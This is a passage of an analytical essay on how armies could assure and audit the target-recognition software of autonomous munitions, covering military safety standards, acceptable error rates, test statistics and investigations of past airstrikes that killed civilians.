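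Under the same policy, what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war", and exceptional circumstances such as actual or imminent combat can justify otherwise unacceptable risks. That makes sense for a crew that has to fly a damaged helicopter out of danger, but it would be a poor reason to accept more strikes on tractors, because the rule of distinction is meant for combat and does not relax when it begins.

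The American counterpart, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), sets out a standard method for finding hazards and reducing the risk from them. It combines the severity of each possible accident with its probability, and a designated official decides whether to accept the resulting risk. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever that official is willing to accept without further mitigation. For software, how rigorous the work must be also depends on how much control the software has, so a recogniser that can trigger a strike on its own calls for more rigour than one that advises an operator.

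The probability rating is a problem when conditions have changed. When engineers have no figures, the standard has them choose a verbal description, according to slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association. Someone who doesn't know how often snow produces false alarms can therefore rate a false engagement "remote" and place it in the risk matrix, where the rating looks like a finding. A safety case with indicators would require the same person to state what observation would prove that rating wrong.

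The standard covers a system's whole life and includes a task for reviewing engineering changes, defect reports and accidents. But the numbered tasks bind a contractor only if the contract specifies them. Some organisations have their own rules for changes. At one test complex, the US Air Force requires officials to reassess risks and accept them again whenever somebody modifies a system.

The standard's original foreword focuses on protecting the department's own personnel and property from accidents. The latest version is the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). By 2024 a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, according to NDIA (2024), and a further revision was possible. A revision could make false engagements more central to safety work by treating it as a safety failure when a weapon hits a tractor without malfunctioning, much as ISO 21448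 does for cars.

Britain's military air regulator gives more direct advice on machine learning. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, within a defined domain, and that conventional software monitor them. It says that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible, and calls for continued monitoring for "counter-evidence" to the claim that a system is safe. This is useful because the people who write a safety case usually want approval, so they have more reason to collect evidence that supports it. However, the notice concerns the safety of flight, so a munition might satisfy it by staying in the air and under control, even if it mistook a tractor for a lawful target.

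### What armies cannot borrow

An airliner crash is plainly a failure, and investigators recover the flight recorders, but a munition leaves an explosion and a burnt vehicle whether the target was lawful or civilian. Reporting rules help only after somebody has recognised the mistake. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a draft American scheme that would let military staff and contractors report cases in which AI caused unintended harm, left its approved limits or performed much worse than before. The last two could be detected without a known victim, which makes them more promising for weapons. For example, a munition's log could show that it had flown over snow, outside its approved limits, even if nobody ever identified the vehicle it destroyed.

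Civilian systems also operate mostly among people who cooperate. Cities can warn a car company about roadworks, and patients come back for their next scan. An enemy will try to break the assumptions in a safety case, especially if it learns what they are. If it discovers that the army counts tanks before each launch, it can put out decoys until the count passes 8.7%. An indicator that handles changes in weather well may fail when an enemy manipulates it, so an army should not rely on one that the enemy can easily control. Civilians near a target have no reason to deceive anyone, but they usually can't report errors to the army.

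EASA and the FDA do not build or sell the products they approve, whereas military reviewers generally belong to the same ministry or department as the people who want the weapon. According to USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, safety specialists from the US armed services coordinate their work through a joint group. Such reviewers may be honest and expert, but their superiors are also responsible for winning the war. Formal independence does not guarantee independent checking, since the American aviation regulator had left much of the work of checking the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Still, regulators had the power to ground the aircraft once the danger was clear.

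Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was expensive but possible. Airlines flew other aircraft or cancelled flights, and the American regulator did not let it carry passengers again until late 2020. An army that withdraws a munition during a battle may lose soldiers as a result, so commanders would be under pressure to decide that snow did not really break claim 1, or that the report about the trucks was unreliable. Officials could reduce this pressure by agreeing on narrower uses in advance, such as attacking only tanks in areas without civilians. A commander who can switch to one of those uses has less reason to ignore the indicator than one who would have to stop using the weapon entirely.

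## How much error is acceptable, and how much earlier evidence still counts

The law of distinction specifies no error rate. The officials in the munition example required nine in ten alarms to be right, but they could just as well have required 99 in 100. Until somebody chooses a pass mark, test results cannot show whether a weapon is good enough, either before its first approval or after a change.

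### Soldiers, other weapons and fixed rates

The roboticist Ronald Arkin would compare the weapon with a human soldier. He calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he says he does not expect autonomous weapons to be perfectly ethical, but is convinced that they will eventually behave more ethically than soldiers. He argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that there may be a moral imperative to use them if they can reduce casualties. Wood sets a lower standard in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, arguing that a weapon that looks for enemy uniforms should do about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation. He cites Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which disputes the claim that machines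 can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding.

This standard needs a measured human error rate, and few are public. In the Pentagon's comparison with Maven, analysts identified 84% of objects correctly. That figure combines every kind of mistake, so it doesn't show how often analysts would mistake a civilian vehicle for a lawful target. The analysts were also labelling images, whereas a soldier who is unsure can often wait or move closer before firing. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* therefore rejects comparing machines directly with people and proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones. This comparison is fairer, but testers would have to stage whole missions.

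Even a simple comparison takes a lot of testing. Suppose soldiers mistake 0.2% of civilian vehicles for targets and the weapon mistakes 0.1%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would have to show about 23,500 civilian vehicles to the weapon and as many to soldiers. The result would hold only for the conditions of the test, so a weapon that makes fewer errors than soldiers on summer grassland may make more in snow. Arkin himself calls this "bounded morality", meaning that a system keeps to moral standards only in the situations its designers had in mind.

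Better test results would not satisfy every critic. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics admit. He still thinks such targeting would be wrong, because he believes the principle of distinction does not rest only on outcomes.

Another standard compares the weapon with the best alternative the commander has. Article 57 supports this standard by requiring attackers to choose means that minimise incidental civilian harm. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work among the soldiers. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood supposes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be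 proportionate, so both weapons meet that limit, but the drone would kill fewer people.

A critic can object that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone aims at them. Wood replies that the principle of distinction regulates attacks, which only people can carry out. In his view, the commander directs either weapon at the command centre, and the drone merely executes a process. He argues that if the drone's failure to tell cleaners from soldiers made the attack unlawful, bombing the centre would be unlawful too, because the bomb cannot tell anyone apart.

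This reply works best when the commander has already chosen a military objective and the civilians are inside it. It does not cover a tractor on a winter road, because the tractor would itself be the object attacked, like the bulldozer in Wood's anti-tank example. The standard also becomes lenient when the alternatives are poor. An army whose only other weapon is unguided artillery could use the standard to justify a very inaccurate recogniser, unless the comparison includes waiting or sending scouts.

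A fixed rate avoids that problem. Software engineers have long argued for one in other fields. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements where people otherwise quantify risk. The best-known requirement in civil aviation allows a critical system less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Officials could similarly decide how many false engagements they would tolerate in a campaign and calculate a rate from that number.

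*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that no weapon has a single error rate. A rifle jams more often in a desert than in a temperate forest, but less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out. A missile that homes on the strongest radio source works as designed when it hits a civilian transmitter, and the mistake was to launch it there. Officials can answer this objection by stating the rate for trained users within a particular operating envelope. They also have to say whether the rate is the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged or the share of strikes that are wrong. In the winter towns, the first is 1% and the second is 34%, so the munition would meet a 1% limit on the first measure and fail it on the second.

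Wood would judge each attack on its facts and set no general rate. This approach is closest to the text of the law, but a commander still has to estimate the expected harm before launching, and that estimate depends on an error rate. Judging attacks one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If each of 1,000 launches carries a 1% risk of a false engagement, every commander may have acted reasonably, yet the army should still expect about ten false engagements. A sensible rule might require the weapon to do at least as well as the best available alternative in the same conditions, and also cap the error rate for each type of mission, so that a weapon with a high error rate is not accepted just because the alternatives are no better.

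### What a faultless test proves

A simple rule approximates the calculation that led to 14,700 civilian vehicles in the re-validation example. After n independent trials without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Trials are independent if, for testers who know the true rate, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule, when n is above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

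To claim with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is under 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a false alarm. If they see one, they need about 4,700 trials in total. The 95% means that a recogniser whose true rate was above the limit would complete 3,000 trials without a false alarm less than 5% of the time, not that this recogniser is 95% likely to be below the limit.

The number of trials the munition needs depends on where the army will use it. Suppose officials allow one false engagement in 1,000 strikes, and the munition flags 95% of lawful targets. To meet that limit in the winter towns, it must wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 51,500, and showing this would take about 154,000 trials without an error. In the cleared areas of the earlier example, it could wrongly flag up to 1.9% of civilian vehicles, and 158 trials without an error would be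 enough.

The classic papers on the limits of testing concern much stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a single failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. A pass mark of 1 in 1,000 is far easier to test. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. For a weapon that targets vehicles, establishing what each vehicle actually was may be the most expensive part of the test.

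According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it just an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Finding and fixing faults also gives diminishing returns, because large faults appear early and later repairs remove only small ones. During tests of one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th, but by then the total running time was almost 12 times what it had been at the 40th.

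Both calculations assume that the tests resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment. In 1993 they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

### When some of the field was never tested

Suppose engineers have improved the munition's recogniser, and it has passed 3,000 faultless trials, so the limit on its false-alarm rate is 0.1%. In winter, 80% of the civilian vehicles it meets resemble those in the tests. The other 20% are of an untested kind, snow-covered tractors. With no results for them, testers cannot rule out that it would flag every one:

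0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 20%

The 3,000 old trials barely affect this result. If testers then run 300 faultless trials on different snow-covered tractors, the limit for tractors falls to 1%, and the overall limit becomes:

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

Each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. To guarantee 95%, testers can calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence, which raises the overall limit to about 0.34%. Adding the limits is also more pessimistic than necessary, because both rates are unlikely to be as high as their limits at the same time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this pessimism compounds when decision makers combine 3/n limits.

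Testers can get a lower limit from the same number of trials by dividing them differently. If they had planned 2,200 trials on the familiar kinds and 1,100 on the tractors, the limit would have been 0.16% at the same confidence. That could change the decision, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.28%, about 87% of the munition's alarms in the winter towns would be right, which fails the nine-in-ten condition. At 0.16%, about 92% would be right, which meets it.

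The calculation is very sensitive to anything missing from the list. If 1% of the civilian vehicles are of a third, unlisted kind, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 1.3%. A random sample of 3,000 civilian vehicles from the winter roads would avoid this problem. If none of them caused a false alarm, the limit would be 0.1% whatever kinds of vehicle were on the roads, for as long as the traffic stayed the same.

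Someone has to identify the objects in these trials correctly. Tests for false alarms use civilian objects, which are easier to obtain than enemy tanks. An army can borrow tractors from farmers on its own or an ally's territory and film them in snow with an unarmed munition. Observers beside a road could also identify passing traffic while the munition flies overhead. Independent testers should choose the vehicles, because the manufacturer would benefit from easy ones. None of these people can tell who is inside an abandoned army truck behind enemy lines, so the limit for such trucks stays at 100%.

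### Carrying old results into new conditions

The coverage calculation either counts an old result in full or ignores it, whereas Bayesian inference can count it in part. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible error rate, and then multiplies each weight by the chance that this rate would have produced the observed results. The conclusion can depend heavily on the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed that figure before testing.

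Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical software, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018). Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000". Many priors fit that statement, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence after taking the results into account, and reports that level of confidence.

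Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a driverless car that has a safe record in winter and will now drive in summer with the same software. They want to know how confident an assessor can be that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. They assume the following:

- For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
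- The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total.
- The car has had no failures in the scenarios observed so far.

After 200 faultless summer scenarios, the reported confidence is 84% with no winter record and 90% with 1,000 faultless winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios are estimated to replace about 120 summer ones.

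The table shows one set of starting beliefs that satisfies all these conditions, and what the results do to it.

| Starting weight | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Chance of 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without failure | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 89% | 85% |
| 10% | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 4% |
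| 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 11% |

Only the first two rows have an acceptable summer rate, so the final confidence is 85%. The reported 90% looks too optimistic because a guaranteed minimum cannot exceed 85%. The paper omits its proof, which makes it hard to tell where the difference arises. With no winter record, the minimum under the same conditions is 83%, so the 1,000 winter scenarios add only about two percentage points. Old evidence has limited value because a car that is faultless in winter but poor in summer, as in the last row, would pass any number of winter tests.

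The assumption that new conditions are no worse than the old ones is harder to defend for the munition than for the car, because the munition moves from easy conditions to hard ones. Nobody could be 90% confident that snow and tractors are no worse than open grassland in July. The assumption would be easier to defend for a weapon that had passed its tests in snow near farms and was moving to summer grassland, which is a reason to test in the hardest conditions first.

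*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after engineers fix a fault found in testing, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. Even that assumption may be too generous for a retrained recogniser, because retraining can make it worse. Being conservative also takes more testing. In three examples from the same paper, an ordinary prior requires 4,602 faultless uses, while the conservative method requires roughly 47,000 to 52,000.

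Sometimes the record is uncertain because nobody knows what kinds of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failures and using the lowest result. For example, if two test recordings might each show a false alarm, testers would calculate the confidence for none, one and two false alarms.

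Some statisticians favor less caution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is better "to be candid than conservative". For example, an army that overstated its new weapon's error rate might keep using an older one that killed more civilians. But a candid prior needs supporting evidence, and after a large shift an assessor may have little except the manufacturer's optimistic expectations.

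A less ambitious approach is to claim only a little reliability at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how regulators can accept a new airliner on limited evidence because at first they need confidence only in a small fleet for about six months. If nothing goes wrong, that record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months. An army could likewise start with a few munitions, but it would have to know whether the targets they struck were lawful.

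### One model in many munitions

The 3/n rule fails when trials are not independent. Suppose testers film 30 tractors 100 times each and see no false alarms. If the recogniser always gives the same answer for the same tractor, they have 30 independent results rather than 3,000, so the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can make assessors far too confident. In its examples, the confidence of an assessor who doubts independence rises with the first faultless tests, then falls towards zero as more come in. A very long faultless run may mean that the tests keep repeating the same easy case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence keeps rising if the system might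 have no faults. Having no faults may be plausible for a simple reactor shutdown program, but hardly for a vehicle recogniser.

Munitions with the same software share its faults. Suppose the recogniser works perfectly in 19 regions out of 20, but in the other a local make of tractor causes a fifth of strikes to go wrong. The average error rate across regions is 1%. If an army launches 100 munitions with independent errors at that rate, it should expect about one false engagement and would almost never see ten. If it launches all 100 in a single region chosen at random, there is a 95% chance of no false engagements and a 5% chance of about 20.

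Testing in one region would probably miss this fault, however many vehicles the testers used. To be 95% confident that fewer than one region in 20 had such a fault, they would need to test in 59 regions chosen at random, run enough trials in each to reveal the fault, and find it in none of them.

Adding a second recogniser that must agree before the munition strikes helps less than multiplying the two error rates suggests. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when separate teams write the programs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two recognisers both classify the same 99% of civilian vehicles correctly,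 and each has a 50% chance of wrongly flagging any vehicle in the remaining 1%. Each then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.0025% of vehicles. Because the same vehicles are hard for both, they are both wrong on 0.25%, which is 100 times as many.

This also complicates the comparison with soldiers. A hundred soldiers with the same average error rate would share some mistakes because of shared training and rumours, but they would probably not all misidentify the same tractor. Munitions that share a model are more likely to make many false engagements at once, so the danger to people in one town can differ even when the average error rates are equal. An army can reduce that risk by launching a few munitions first. In the bad region, ten munitions would have an 89% chance of at least one false engagement. The army could then stop after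 about two false engagements instead of 20, provided somebody found out what the first ten munitions had hit.

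## What can be learned from strikes already carried out

An army could find out what its munitions hit by investigating the strikes afterwards. If investigators could reliably establish what each target had been, their findings would supply the missing reference outcomes. The fullest public evidence on whether this works comes from the American-led air campaign against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. The campaign shows how a modern military records what it has hit, and an army with autonomous weapons might well rely on the same kind of records. Its mistakes reveal little about recognition software, because people chose the targets.

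### What the military checks after a strike

After an airstrike, analysts study aerial video to see whether the weapon had the intended effect on the enemy. This is called battle damage assessment. In *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan describe its limits. They examined more than 1,300 American military assessments of claims that airstrikes had harmed civilians between September 2014 and January 2018, and found that nobody routinely had the job of looking for civilian harm. The military usually looked only after somebody had alleged it, and most allegations came from Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian casualties.

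Reviewers then relied almost entirely on the same video. It often lasted only seconds or minutes, too short to show rescuers bringing out bodies, and it could not show people inside buildings or under market awnings. Officials visited the site in only one of the 1,300 cases and interviewed survivors or witnesses directly in only one more. A former senior official told Khan that people inside the military "would almost never know" that they had misidentified a target.

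Video of a strike can show that a bomb destroyed the intended house, but not that the house was a lawful target. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, killing four members of the family. Democracy Now! (2017) interviewed Razzo and the reporters who investigated the strike. The coalition had counted the dead as ISIS members and kept its video online for over a year as footage of an attack on a car-bomb factory. In the military's review of what is evidently the same strike, Hathaway and Khan found that analysts had watched men open a gate for arriving cars and taken this as a sign of controlled access. The analysts saw no weapons but discounted this because they believed ISIS kept its weapons out of sight.

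Sometimes the aftermath of a strike seems to confirm a mistake. In November 2016 an American task force near Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, which can be used in explosives. It struck a truck leaving the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions, which suggested that the truck had been carrying explosives. The task force got approval to bomb three buildings on that evidence. A later review found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions, and concluded that the compound was probably a cotton gin. If engineers had used the first assessment to train a recogniser, they would have trained it to classify what was probably a cotton gin as an explosives factory.

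A count of the dead may not show how many were civilians. After a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria, the military said it had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not classify the other 60 dead as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Civilians therefore made up between 5% and 80% of the 80 dead, depending on how many of those 60 were civilians.

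### The ground survey in northern Iraq

According to Common Dreams (2017), Khan and another journalist, Anand Gopal, visited nearly 150 bombing sites between April 2016 and June 2017 to check airstrikes. Their systematic sample of 103 strikes came from three places that ISIS had held: a dense neighbourhood of East Mosul, the town of Qayyarah and the smaller settlement of Shura.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an Airwars interview, describes how the investigators built the sample. They went from house to house and compared satellite images from before and after the bombing to avoid missing destroyed buildings. They left out houses that local people had demolished in revenge after ISIS left. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS use, and checked each reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators. Because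 the sample included strikes that had hit ISIS as well as those that had killed civilians, they could calculate how often strikes killed civilians, which they could not have done from a list of known mistakes.

About one in five of the strikes in Khan and Gopal's sample had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, so the rate in the sample was 31 times as high. Khan and Gopal counted 75 civilian deaths, none of which the coalition had acknowledged by December 2017. The Iraqi air force may have carried out some of the strikes, but 21 of the deaths came from strikes within 50 metres of a location in the coalition's own log.

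The figure of 31 probably overstates the gap because it compares three populated places with a whole country, where many strikes presumably hit fighters or vehicles far from any civilians. Other features of the survey would make the gap look smaller. It left out West Mosul, where the fighting was among the most destructive, and all its strikes came before a rule change in December 2016 that let more commanders approve strikes. The coalition also had unusually good informants in the area. Children of ISIS members are missing from the count because their families had fled or were in camps.

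In 2021 Khan published a larger series based on military assessments she obtained by suing the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the military counted 1,417 civilians killed by airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, and that it had dismissed many allegations after barely examining them. Khan visited the sites of about 60 incidents that the military had accepted as credible, and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. Even in the accepted cases, according to Hathaway and Khan, the casualties verified on the ground were nearly double the number the coalition had acknowledged.

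The records were also weakest on misidentification, the error that matters most for distinction. Mistaking civilians for combatants was a factor in 4% of the cases the military accepted, but in 17% of the cases at the sites Khan's team visited. The visited sites were not a random sample, so 17% is not an estimate for the whole campaign. Still, misidentification would be easy to miss in the video, because an analyst who believes a house belongs to ISIS will tend to see the people in it as fighters.

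### How missing reports make a weapon look accurate

Suppose an army made 1,000 strikes with the invented munition in the winter towns, and 34% of them hit something that was not a lawful target. The table shows what the army's records would contain if it learned of every mistake, half of them, or one in 31, the gap in the Iraq figures. The Iraq figures cover strikes that killed any civilians, including lawful strikes on military targets, so the last column is only an illustration.

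| | Every mistake recorded | Half recorded | One in 31 recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded false engagements | 340 | 170 | 11 |
| Apparent error rate | 34% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Average number of strikes up to the third report | 9 | 18 | 274 |
| Average number of false engagements up to the third report | 3 | 6 | 93 |

If only one in every 31 mistakes were recorded, the munition would seem to be right 98.9% of the time, when in fact only two in three of its alarms are right. It would easily pass the condition that nine in ten alarms must be right. Kwik's scheme, in which commanders respond to shared reports of mistakes, would be very slow to start.

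A clean record can mislead in the same way. By the 3/n rule, 300 strikes with no recorded false engagement put the error rate below about 1%, but only if the army learns of every mistake. If it learns of only one in 31, the same record puts the rate only below about 31%. In Khan and Gopal's sample, someone relying on the coalition's acknowledgements would have seen 103 strikes with no civilian deaths and might have concluded that fewer than 3% of such strikes killed civilians, when the survey found that about 20% did.

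Unrecorded mistakes also distort comparisons between weapons. Suppose infantry with an older weapon are wrong 10% of the time but walk up to every target afterwards, so their army records every mistake. The munition's mistakes far behind enemy lines, where nobody can check, go unrecorded. The older weapon's recorded error rate is therefore nine times the munition's, although its true error rate is less than a third as high.

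### A Tornado and a petrol station

Investigators can sometimes learn a great deal from one strike. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Nobody disputed what the target was or that hitting it was a mistake, so a British board of inquiry could concentrate on the cause.

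The board found that the Patriot system had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad, covering missiles from around the world when Iraq was likely to have only a few kinds. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Because people made that decision, this was not an autonomous attack, and the rule of distinction protects civilians rather than allies. But criteria that broad could also have fitted an airliner, and the board identified them precisely enough for engineers to change them.

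The second case is much less clear. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that made the case widely known. Ukrainian officials and experts believe that people sent the drone to the petrol station and that its onboard software then chose what to hit, probably propane tanks.

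They base this on several findings. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the roughly six flying together was transmitting. The memory of the computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so experts could look at its stored pictures of the terrain and at its code, which they say showed what kinds of targets it had learned to attack. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people. The newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* cautions in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a programmed route. The case for autonomy therefore rests mainly on the code, and outsiders would need to see it to check the experts' interpretation.

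According to Outlook India, the assessment comes from the Ukrainian side and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. The Insider reports that the drone also failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching its target. The conclusions we can draw about the software from these deaths depend on what the drone was doing.

| What the drone may have been doing | What the strike would show about its recogniser |
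|---|---|
| Looking for propane tanks, on instructions | It may have worked, and the drone then hit the wrong thing because it flew badly |
| Looking for military equipment, and mistaking propane tanks for it | It raised a false alarm |
| Flying to a fixed point without choosing a target | Nothing |

If the instructions were to hit propane tanks, the main legal questions are about the people who chose a petrol station and whether it was supplying the army. An engineer who recorded the strike in a database as a recognition error would be guessing. The Patriot inquiry did not have this difficulty, because nobody suspected the battery's crew of wanting to shoot down an ally. When an enemy kills civilians, investigators also have to establish its intentions, but the enemy holds the orders and target profile that would settle the question.

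Armies can find out more about errors involving their own troops. In a GZERO Media interview about Ukraine's military AI, the interviewee described cases in which software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody was killed, and the people who noticed the error knew who the soldier was. An army could collect such cases cheaply by running its recognition software on its own positions. These cases would show how often the software confuses the two sides, but not how often it mistakes civilians for fighters.

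### Which strikes get examined

Investigators of past strikes see only what a weapon attacked, so they cannot calculate its false-alarm rate. They also see only some of the strikes, and those are not typical. Suppose 400 of a weapon's 1,000 strikes were on open land that the army has since captured, and 20 of those were wrong. The other 600 were near towns that the enemy still holds, and 320 of those were wrong. If investigators inspect every wreck they can reach, they will find an error rate of 5%, when the true rate is 34%. If they look only into complaints from families, they will find mostly mistakes and put the rate far too high.

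Secrecy hides other strikes. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. The report did not appear until June 2026. Meduza also notes that Ukraine is testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, and that nobody has reported any deaths. Few people are in a position to check, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has died.

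The side that fired usually controls the evidence and has the most to lose from it. In many of the cases that Hathaway and Khan read, the unit that made the strike also investigated it. At Baghuz, the ground unit that had ordered the strike assessed the casualties. Reviewers can also reject a claim because their own records are incomplete. After a strike in al-Bab in February 2017, an officer found neither video nor chat logs and recommended closing the case. The press release said there was "insufficient information" but did not mention that the missing information was the military's own.

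The side that was hit has interests too. Ukraine wants the world to see Russian drones as dangerous, which is a reason to want somebody else to examine the code, though not to reject Ukraine's findings about Zaporizhzhia.

### Logs, outside investigators, audits and civilian reports

Some of these problems have a technical remedy. The military rejected more than half of the allegations it classed as non-credible because it could find no record of a strike in the area. Hathaway and Khan show that its records were often wrong. For the strike on the cotton gin, one military document placed the target 11 kilometres north of Raqqa, while the coordinates given to Airwars were more than 100 kilometres south-east of the city. An autonomous munition could automatically record the time, its position, what it sensed, how closely the object matched the target profile, and which other objects it passed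 over. Investigators could use the record of passed-over objects to begin to estimate the false-alarm rate.

The recorder would usually be destroyed with the munition, so the munition would have to transmit its data before impact, which jamming can prevent. The Ukrainians were able to read a computer recovered from the wreckage, but an army would want to encrypt the data, and then investigators on the other side could not read it. Somebody also has to keep the recordings. An officer reviewing a 2017 strike in Mosul was about to reject an allegation of civilian harm when, after repeated requests, he obtained the video, which showed civilians in the blast. The rules already required units to preserve such evidence, but a central archive outside the unit's control would make it harder to lose.

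Even a perfect log would not show who was inside an abandoned army truck. Finding out takes an investigator on the ground, preferably from outside the unit. Help Net Security's opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls for international rules on reporting incidents and for investigators with forensic skills and the authority to look into strikes. Their work would still be limited by access. Khan and Gopal could survey the three places in Iraq only after ISIS had lost them. On a front that does not move, investigators might wait years, and by then witnesses would have left and the rubble would be gone.

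Random audits avoid bias in which strikes are investigated. Suppose a central office picked 100 of the munition's 1,000 strikes at random and investigators identified every target. If 34 of the targets were not lawful, the army could be 95% confident that the share across all 1,000 strikes was between about 25% and 43%, far above the 10% it had accepted. It could also check how many of the 34 its ordinary reports had caught. If they had caught only one or two, it should not trust them.

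Auditors need a rule for cases that nobody can resolve. If investigators could identify only 70 of the 100 targets, and ten of those were not lawful, the share of wrong strikes in the sample could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Counting the 30 unresolved cases as lawful would give 10%, just good enough for approval. The coalition's press releases encouraged this reading by listing cases with too little evidence as "non-credible". Honest auditors would publish both ends of the range and, if most of the unresolved strikes were near towns, treat the higher end as more likely.

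Civilians often know what a weapon hit long before the military does, and reports from Airwars and others started many of the investigations that found mistakes. But the military's review process has to be able to use what civilians report. In April 2015, strikes hit an electricity substation in East Mosul. Videos online showed badly injured children, yet the military rejected the claim of civilian casualties, partly because a witness said the third bomb fell 15 minutes after the second, which did not match its own records. After the journalist Azmat Khan visited the site, the military accepted that 18 civilians had died.

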